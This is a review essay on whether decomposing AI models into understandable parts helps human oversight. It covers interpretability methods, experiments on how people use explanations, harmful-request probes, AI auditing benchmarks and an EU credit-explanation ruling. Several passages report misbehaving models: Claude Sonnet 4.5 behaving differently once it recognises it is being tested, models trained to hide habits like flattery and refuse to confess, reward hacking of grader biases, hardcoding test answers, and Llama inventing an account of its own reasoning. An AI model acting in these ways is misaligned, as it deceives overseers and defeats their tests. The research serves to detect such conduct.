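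Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are more divisible than image models because they represent classes more separately. But BERT failed one of its two tasks, and they tried only one set of images. They suggest that BERT failed because the task had only four classes, so each component had to handle a wider range of text, though they acknowledge that the two text tasks differ in other ways.

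Failing the test also doesn't show that a network has no parts. The test checks for a separate component behind each answer, but a network's parts might have separate jobs and each contribute to many answers. An image model could use one part to detect wheels and another to detect windows, and rely on both to recognise cars and lorries. Those parts might be easy to understand, but the components for "car" and "lorry" would overlap heavily. VPD allows this kind of sharing, and 95 pieces helped to predict both "her" and "his".

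### More than one right answer

Even when a network can be divided into parts, there may be several ways to divide it. Suppose a small network detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check whether the first is on and the second off, or the reverse. Both procedures give the same answer in all four cases, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses.

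*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that looking inside a network may not be enough to tell the two procedures apart, even though their intermediate steps differ. It separates the question of what procedure the network follows from the question of where in the network each step takes place. In the networks it studied, several different circuits reproduced the behaviour without errors, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several procedures also passed a test of intermediate steps perfectly, and the steps of one procedure could match different parts of the network equally well.

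As *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) points out, those networks were tiny and performed toy tasks, which made it possible to list every candidate explanation. In the paper's own example, two common forms of ablation, setting a unit's activity to zero and replacing it with activity from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same units. The paper also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for one task that were all small and faithful.

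VPD also produces different pieces when it is run from different random starting points. Bushnaq and colleagues compared each piece with its closest match in another run, on a scale where 1 means identical. The patterns that pieces respond to scored 0.52 on average, and the patterns that pieces add scored 0.48, compared with about 0.13 before training. Single-layer transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81. Imperfect training may explain some of the difference between runs, but the researchers also doubt that there is one correct set of pieces. They suggest that networks contain so much redundancy that many sets may be equally faithful.

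A network that can be decomposed in more than one way would be a problem for anyone hoping to discover its parts as a chemist discovers the elements in a sample. An overseer could use either of two decompositions if both led to the same predictions about new inputs and the same repairs. But the two may agree only on the inputs tried so far, and that agreement gives no reason to prefer either.

### Choosing the shortest description

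One way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the shortest. Gauderis and colleagues turn this into a rule based on minimum description length, a principle from statistics that measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to write it down. People first decide how much inaccuracy they will accept. Among the decompositions that are accurate enough, they then look for the one with the smallest total:

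L = L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(meanings)

Wiring is how the parts connect. The last term measures how hard it is to explain in human terms what the parts do. The rule discourages both a single huge part, which needs a long description, and thousands of tiny parts, which need a lot of wiring.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the first two terms with a linear model that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire.

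| Division | Weights | Parts and wires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 bits |
| An early stage that feeds both animal and colour | 208 | 10 | 1,824 bits |
| Separate paths for animal and colour | 200 | 9 | 1,744 bits |

The separate paths are the shortest of the three and the easiest to understand, because a person can study how the model recognises animals without thinking about colour.

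The example also shows how the rule can go wrong. The animal path has two linear stages with 136 weights in total. A single stage with 64 weights would give exactly the same answers and save another 576 bits on the weights alone, so the shortest description would leave out the intermediate stage even if the network really had one. The one-step shortcuts that a cross-layer transcoder introduced in a toy model were a similar mistake. To prevent this, the accuracy requirement has to cover the values inside the original network as well as its outputs.

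Shortness is also hard to define for a real network. VPD favours simple pieces that are needed for few inputs, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates their goal of a short description of the computation. Two pieces may each be short to write down and still interact in a complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

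The cost of meanings is harder still, because it depends on the reader. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but nobody can read it. Gauderis and colleagues accordingly say that a shorter decomposition is an improvement only if

bits saved on parts and wiring ≥ bits added to meanings

They conjecture that the two sides usually work together, because the regularities that a model exploits are often ones that people recognise too. They suggest building this into the measure by counting fewer bits for the kinds of parts that people tend to understand. But someone has to know which kinds those are, and counting bits can't establish that. A model judged VPD's pieces in the intruder test, which can't replace having a person try to use them.

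## An experiment on whether people catch a model's mistakes

Readable parts help an overseer only if people who see them make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

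### One model in four versions

The researchers built two linear models. One used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only which inputs the model used and the price it predicted. Four groups therefore got the same predictions and differed only in how many inputs their model used and whether they could see its weights. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment.

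This design separates the effect of a model's simplicity from the effect of seeing its parts. A surrogate is usually both simpler than the original model and open to inspection, so comparing the two can't show which difference helps people.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The first ten of these were ordinary, but the last was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. It would have valued the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000, so it added $700,000 for two bathrooms that would take up much of the living space.

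### What people did with each version

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The table, based on the version published in 2021, shows their average errors on the ten ordinary apartments.

| Version of the model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, workings shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
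| Eight inputs, workings shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the model best when it had few inputs and they could see its weights. Those who saw eight weights predicted it worst of all the groups, which fits Lipton's point that a model with readable parts can still be too big to work through in one's head.

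Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. The researchers had expected participants to follow the simple, visible model more closely than the one with eight inputs and hidden workings, but they found no significant difference. The model's prices for these apartments were off by roughly $170,000 on average, and participants would have done better to copy them than to adjust them.

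For the three-bathroom apartment, the two groups that saw the model's workings gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for the two groups that didn't. Seeing the workings kept people's estimates closer to the model's mistaken one, although the researchers had expected it to help people notice the mistake.

The other unusual apartment was a real one that had sold for $649,000. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both models overpriced it by more than $450,000. Participants with a model made larger errors on it than those without one, and seeing the model's workings increased their errors further.

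A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave much the same results.

### Why the workings got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which the extra numbers on the screen draw attention away from the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the weights had just worked out the model's inflated price when they gave their own. People who couldn't see them apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price and started from that.

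In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, then revised them. This time, seeing the model's workings did no harm. That fits both explanations, because participants had already studied each apartment and had their own estimate as an anchor.

The researchers ran a fourth experiment to try to separate the two causes. Its 800 participants used only the two-input model and no longer had to guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. Half of them also saw a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

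| Version | Average estimate, 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | Average estimate, 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Workings shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Workings hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Workings shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Workings hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again stayed closer to its mistaken price, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole cause. When people were warned, both groups moved further from the model's price, and the remaining differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

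The researchers take this as support for information overload. But the workings in this experiment consisted of only two weights and a fixed adjustment, which is not much information. People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see the simple arithmetic behind it, and a warning would counteract that too. A pilot for the third experiment offers some support for this explanation. Participants who had seen the two weights began to give prices close to the model's before they saw its prediction, as if they had adopted the value it assigned to a bathroom. The researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

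The researchers also knew in advance which apartments were odd, which made the warning easier to give than it would be in practice. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them.

### How far this transfers

The participants were laypeople who earned $1 to $2.50 for a single session. They had at most ten practice apartments and got no feedback on the later ones. Someone who used the same model every day would probably learn that it overvalues bathrooms.

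Visible weights can help experts, as the researchers' own work shows. They designed the odd apartments after seeing from the weights that the model would add too much for extra bathrooms. Seeing the same number did not protect lay participants from the mistake. A specialist overseeing a language model would have more training than the participants, but would also have far more parts to examine, few of them as clear as the amount added for a bathroom.

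Models also make mistakes often in such experiments, because a study of oversight needs errors for people to catch. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) uses a house-price model of only decent accuracy so that participants won't rely on it every time. People who work with a model that is nearly always right may be less watchful.

### People often skip the explanation

Later studies suggest that many people hardly read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion most, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

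In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the participants who received this test missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice in all of these cases, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but not well. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. Such explanations make people agree more without making them much better at judging the advice. These results are exploratory, and the text explanations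 came from a later round with a different AI system, so the comparison between formats is uncertain.

Making explanations more correct may not solve the problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes earlier research in which, for some datasets, people understood a model less well when its explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were also more complex.

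### How much an explanation could have helped

An explanation can also fail because there was little for it to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to measure this. An explanation calculated from a model's inputs and output contains no information that they lack, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. It can help real people only because they don't make full use of the information they have. The most it could add is

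Δ = R(inputs) − R(nothing)

where R(inputs) is the best average score anyone could get by using the inputs perfectly, and R(nothing) is the best score from giving the same answer every time. Suppose 90 percent of a bank's borrowers repay their loans, and perfect use of their applications would predict the outcome correctly for 92 percent. No explanation could then raise accuracy more than two points above that of someone who always predicts repayment.

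A second measure replaces R(nothing) with the best score obtainable from people's unaided decisions, so it counts only information they haven't already used. Researchers can compare both measures with the improvement they observe in an experiment.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without help, they captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so they could still improve a lot. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 percentage points. Much of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with which words influenced the model.

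In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. This was predictable, because the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already got from the reviews. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

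They also tried the method on a decomposition. They trained two transformers, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data that didn't, and extracted features with sparse autoencoders. The three most important features for a text held nearly all the information needed to tell which model was which. Yet those three features raised a judge's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so the result may not hold for people, but it shows how researchers can use the measure to tell whether an explanation lacks information or the judge fails to use it.

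### Bias charts in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 48 lay people to grant or refuse parole in invented cases based on real criminal records. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates.

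| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60% | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 59% | 17 points | 19 points |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 60% | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the last column gives a reason to doubt this. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time will still do better on one group than the other by luck, and the gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study ruled this problem out, but luck alone would produce gaps of about the size they found, so the study is weak evidence of an effect.

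The charts also came from a random-number generator and the advice was right only half the time, so neither could help anyone judge a candidate. If the charts did make people fairer, they probably did so by making them think about bias, not by helping them understand the AI. Participants found the system harder to use with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they decided alone.

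### What makes a part understandable to an overseer

The price a model assigns to a bathroom is about as easy to understand as a part of a model can be, and people who had only two weights to consider could use them to predict the model's output. But many of them apparently didn't ask whether a third bathroom in a small apartment was really worth $350,000. A part can be easy to understand, and even help people predict the model's output, without helping them catch its mistakes.

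A part is useful for oversight only if a person can recognise when it is wrong. To do that, the person needs outside knowledge to compare it with, as the doctor who corrects one curve in the pneumonia model has. They also need to know which cases the part applies to. A weight of $350,000 may be a reasonable average for ordinary apartments but badly wrong for this one. The red warning gave people a rough idea of where the weights applied without explaining the model, and it improved their estimates whether or not they could see the weights.

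The person's task matters too. The participants were pricing apartments, and the weights were additional information on the screen. The researchers who designed the odd apartments were examining the model itself, as were the people who found a mix-up in the bicycle-rental data by reading Tan and colleagues' curves. Visible parts may therefore be more useful for auditing a model than for checking its answers one at a time. The apartment experiments can't show whether people need visible parts to correct a model, because participants could change their own estimates but not the weights.

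## Detecting harmful requests: whether oversight needs a full decomposition

Companies that run chatbots want to know when a user is asking for help with something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect such requests with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so the team judged autoencoders by whether they beat simpler methods at a practical task.

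### A linear probe

The simpler method was a linear probe, which is a linear model that takes a network's activity as its input. To build one, people collect requests labelled harmful or harmless, run the network on them and record the activity at one layer. They then choose weights that make

score = w·h + b

high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Here h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each activation and b is a constant. The network itself doesn't change.

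A linear probe detects one property, which someone has to choose in advance, without dividing the network into parts. It doesn't simplify the network either, because it predicts labels assigned by people rather than the network's outputs. An accurate probe shows that the network's activity contains information about that property, but not that the network uses the information. It can therefore flag a harmful request without explaining why a model agreed to it.

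The researchers tested both methods on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They used 4,046 requests for training, plus 1,014 of the same kinds and 3,850 of new kinds. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The new kinds came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

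Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoders to do better on the new kinds. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and they thought a probe that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to.

Instead, the linear probe did better than the probes that used autoencoder features. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new kinds. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training requests. With about 20 features, a probe was nearly perfect on familiar kinds but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

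The researchers also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activity. This probe scored about 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of request and 0.048 below it on new kinds. On new kinds, it ranked the harmless request above the harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The autoencoder had apparently dropped information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, much as the simplified bracket-matching network did with unfamiliar strings.

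Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, which would be a problem for the whole approach. Or the autoencoders may have failed to find the right concepts, which better training might fix. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed differences of this kind before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can also expose such flaws.

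The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring models. One task on one model would be weak evidence for that decision, but the team also relied on several parallel studies with negative results. In one of these, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes across many datasets and found that those built on autoencoder features rarely performed best.

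### Starting with the simplest method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, generalizes from this experience. It advises researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and to start with the simplest methods, such as questioning the model, reading its written reasoning or fitting a probe. It recommends developing something more complex only if these fail.

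The team mainly argues that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress. In 2024 it judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. The team learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

Its leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts and took the difference in activity as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the model's activity during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had only a rough idea of what was happening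 inside the model, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this one direction.

A stand-in task can also mislead. According to the essay, a lie detector might score well on one by catching only models that openly state their intention to lie, and then miss any that deceive more carefully.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the researchers who built OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends trying to understand networks completely. He compares testing a model's outward behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each test rules out little, and the conclusions drawn from them may be wrong. He likens complete understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and inspect everything, and so can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most where different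 hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model behaves well only because it is scheming.

Gao's other argument is that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future models, and that people who understand why it works are more likely to foresee its failure. He also argues that the ambitious approach does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanations of those parts and measure how much worse the model performs. By the strictest tests of this kind, he says, every existing method scores zero, which leaves plenty of room for measurable improvement.

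The Sonnet case is evidence for both sides. Changing one direction in the model's activity separated two hypotheses that the ordinary tests could not, and it didn't require a full decomposition. But the DeepMind essay acknowledges that it is hard to verify that such a change removes only the model's awareness of being tested. The 8 percent might include misbehaviour that the change itself caused, and knowing how the model uses that direction would help settle whether it does.

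Gao's difficulty is how much of the model someone would have to understand first. An answer based on a few parts is safe only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The six-piece explanation of why a model predicted "her" after "The princess lost" failed for this reason. The DeepMind team adds that when researchers switch off one part of a network, others may compensate, so the part looks less important than it was.

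### Whether a short mechanism exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that AI models contain a mechanism people could understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare models to the weather and the brain, where many weak interactions produce behaviour that no single component has. Meteorologists predict rain without tracking individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress them into a paragraph. If someone could, the model would probably not have needed to be so large.

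Their most important point for oversight is that an explanation short enough to read will tend to leave out the cases that no simple rule covers. Much of a large model's complexity deals with these cases, and they are also where a system is most likely to do something dangerous. This objection applies to both surrogates and pruned decompositions, and it fits the bank's shortened sum, which was wrong about exactly the rare borrowers.

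This matters less for a decomposition that people consult one part at a time. A mechanic repairing a brake doesn't need a paragraph describing the whole car. The weather analogy is also weaker than it seems, because traditional forecasting programs still use parts. They divide the atmosphere into cells rather than molecules and calculate how neighbouring cells affect each other.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down by looking for meaningful patterns of activity across many units, then strengthening or suppressing them. The linear probe and the change to Sonnet both work at this level. They show that these tasks didn't require finding understandable structure at lower levels, though such structure may still exist.

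### Training one model to explain another

A fourth approach leaves most of the understanding to another AI model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written partly in reply to Nanda and Gao, proposes training assistants on tasks such as predicting a model's behaviour from its internal activity, which they can do well only by learning something about the model's structure. People would then question the assistants. According to the essay, with enough data and computing power, the assistants would come to understand the whole model, even if no person did.

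Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such an assistant for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has two parts. An encoder converts the model's activity at each position in a text into a short list of concepts:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

Here a is the activity. W₁ and b determine how strongly each of 32,768 concepts is present, and TopK keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero. W₂ turns these back into a form the decoder can use. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition. It receives the concepts and a question, but not the original activity. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to find concepts useful for many questions.

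For most of the training, the researchers used ordinary web text, giving the decoder the concepts from one passage and training both parts to predict the next passage. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its users, such as whether they were married. They scored each concept by how well a short description of it predicted when it would be active, and the decoder by whether its answers were right.

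In one test, the researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers it couldn't produce on its own and put the answers in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it found them, Llama usually made up a clever method of calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut more often than Llama did. But it did best when the researchers removed the list of concepts and gave it Llama's activity directly, so turning the activity into readable concepts lost useful information.

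The list does let people check some of the decoder's answers. For example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what else Llama was considering, its answers mentioned dates or times in about 30 percent of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90 percent. Earlier research found that suppressing units related to dates corrects Llama's error, which is good evidence that the concepts matter. The evidence is weaker for the decoder's claim that Llama refuses harmful requests partly from fear of legal liability. A concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 refusals, but its description also includes full stops, so it may be active on many harmless requests too.

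### Putting activity into words

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation, the model's internal activity at a single position in a text, and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. As Anthropic explains in a summary of the work, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the reconstruction serves as an indirect check on the description.

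The score is

1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the real activity, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activity. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

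The descriptions also make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training doesn't reduce that rate. For a passage on Korean history, for example, a description may name a book that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more if they recur at several positions. They can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

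By the definitions used here, a verbal description is a simplification. It leaves out 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activity, and its sentences are not parts that add up to the variation it captures. Unlike a surrogate, which approximates the model's outputs, it approximates the model's internal state at one moment. It is also less transparent than the decision trees and linear models that people usually choose as surrogates, because a large language model writes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given sentence, and that the writing model might infer things the activity doesn't contain.

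A concept decoder only partly decomposes a model's activity. Its encoder divides the activity into concepts but leaves out most of the weaker ones, and its decoder is as opaque as the model it describes. An overseer who relies on either method has to decide how far to trust a second model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test, which would reduce the need for trust but not remove it.

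### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can compare these methods by planting a flaw in a model and checking which methods find it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, in each of 24 small models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 inputs. They had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times. It could submit data for invented patients and receive predictions, but could not look inside the model. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

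It also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. A script written with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24.

Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra write a surrogate for each model. On two networks without planted flaws, they compared surrogates written with and without access to the weights. Access raised the share of variance they captured only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951. Liu and Yang did not test whether access helps to find a flaw, and a model with 25 inputs is much easier to explore from outside than a language model.

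Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each version with different tools and made ten guesses at the habit. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without examining the tested model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

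Internal methods helped with only some of the models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, while the best outside tool reached 86.6 percent. On models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with internal methods than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders helped expose a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising success on one model from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two outside tools found it in 15.

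Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. One model cheated on coding tests by storing the expected answers in its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can reveal the right evidence without helping an investigator find the flaw. The apartment experiments found a similar problem in people.

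Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result for internal methods. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained for an earlier study to have a hidden motive. It tried to get high scores from the program that graded its answers in training by exploiting that program's supposed biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. AI investigators that used verbal descriptions could find this motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when investigators could search the part of the training data that described the biases, the search was enough and the descriptions added nothing.

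Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that narrow training often leaves an odd concept in that activity, unrelated to the prompt, which an investigator can look for. The researchers therefore studied mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

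They gave an AI model 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a related question-answering tool than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Of the claims where the change did affect the behaviour, only 0.6 percent had a verbal description that stated the connection.

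Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the verbal descriptions added to Anthropic's investigations. They described four of the published cases to older Claude models without giving the cause. For each case, the model's first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60 percent of attempts. Generating plausible explanations may therefore be easier than telling which one is true.

These results are stronger evidence against current tools for reading a model's activity than against decomposition itself. The investigators could read the activity but not change it, and no tool traced how one part of the model affected another. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to weights or circuits. The investigators also had no complete decomposition to work with, since none exists for a large language model. A more direct test of Gao's view would ask investigators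 to tell apart two models that behave alike on every available test, but for different reasons.

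## A refused phone contract: the explanation European law requires

A customer rejected because of a computed score usually has to rely on what the company tells them, and can't question the model as often as they like, as the AI investigators in those tests could. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives such people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), set out what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

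### CK's credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when a decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that CK could not tell from what the agency had told her how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the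 city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce it because they considered that the agency had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

CK then took the city to an administrative court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said it should also give her a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Apart from that list, the expert was asking for a full decomposition of CK's score.

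The Vienna court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused a contract. It asked the CJEU how much the agency had to disclose, whether CK must be able to check that the information was true, and what should happen if it included trade secrets or other people's data.

The CJEU had already decided a similar case in 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by arguing that the phone operator made the final decision.

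### What the court decided

The CJEU held that a person in CK's position can require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and the court reasoned that they cannot do so properly without understanding why it was made.

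The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just send the person a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step. It also can't refuse to explain its model because the model is complex. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", though it is an unofficial summary.

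The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it showed her how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, presents this as a requirement, but the judgment only offers it as an option.

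The agency has to explain how it obtained the score that led to CK being refused, even if it sent her a different one. In that case, accurately explaining the equal-weighting score it sent her would not be enough.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires authorities and courts to weigh the interests in each case.

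### Both approaches against this standard

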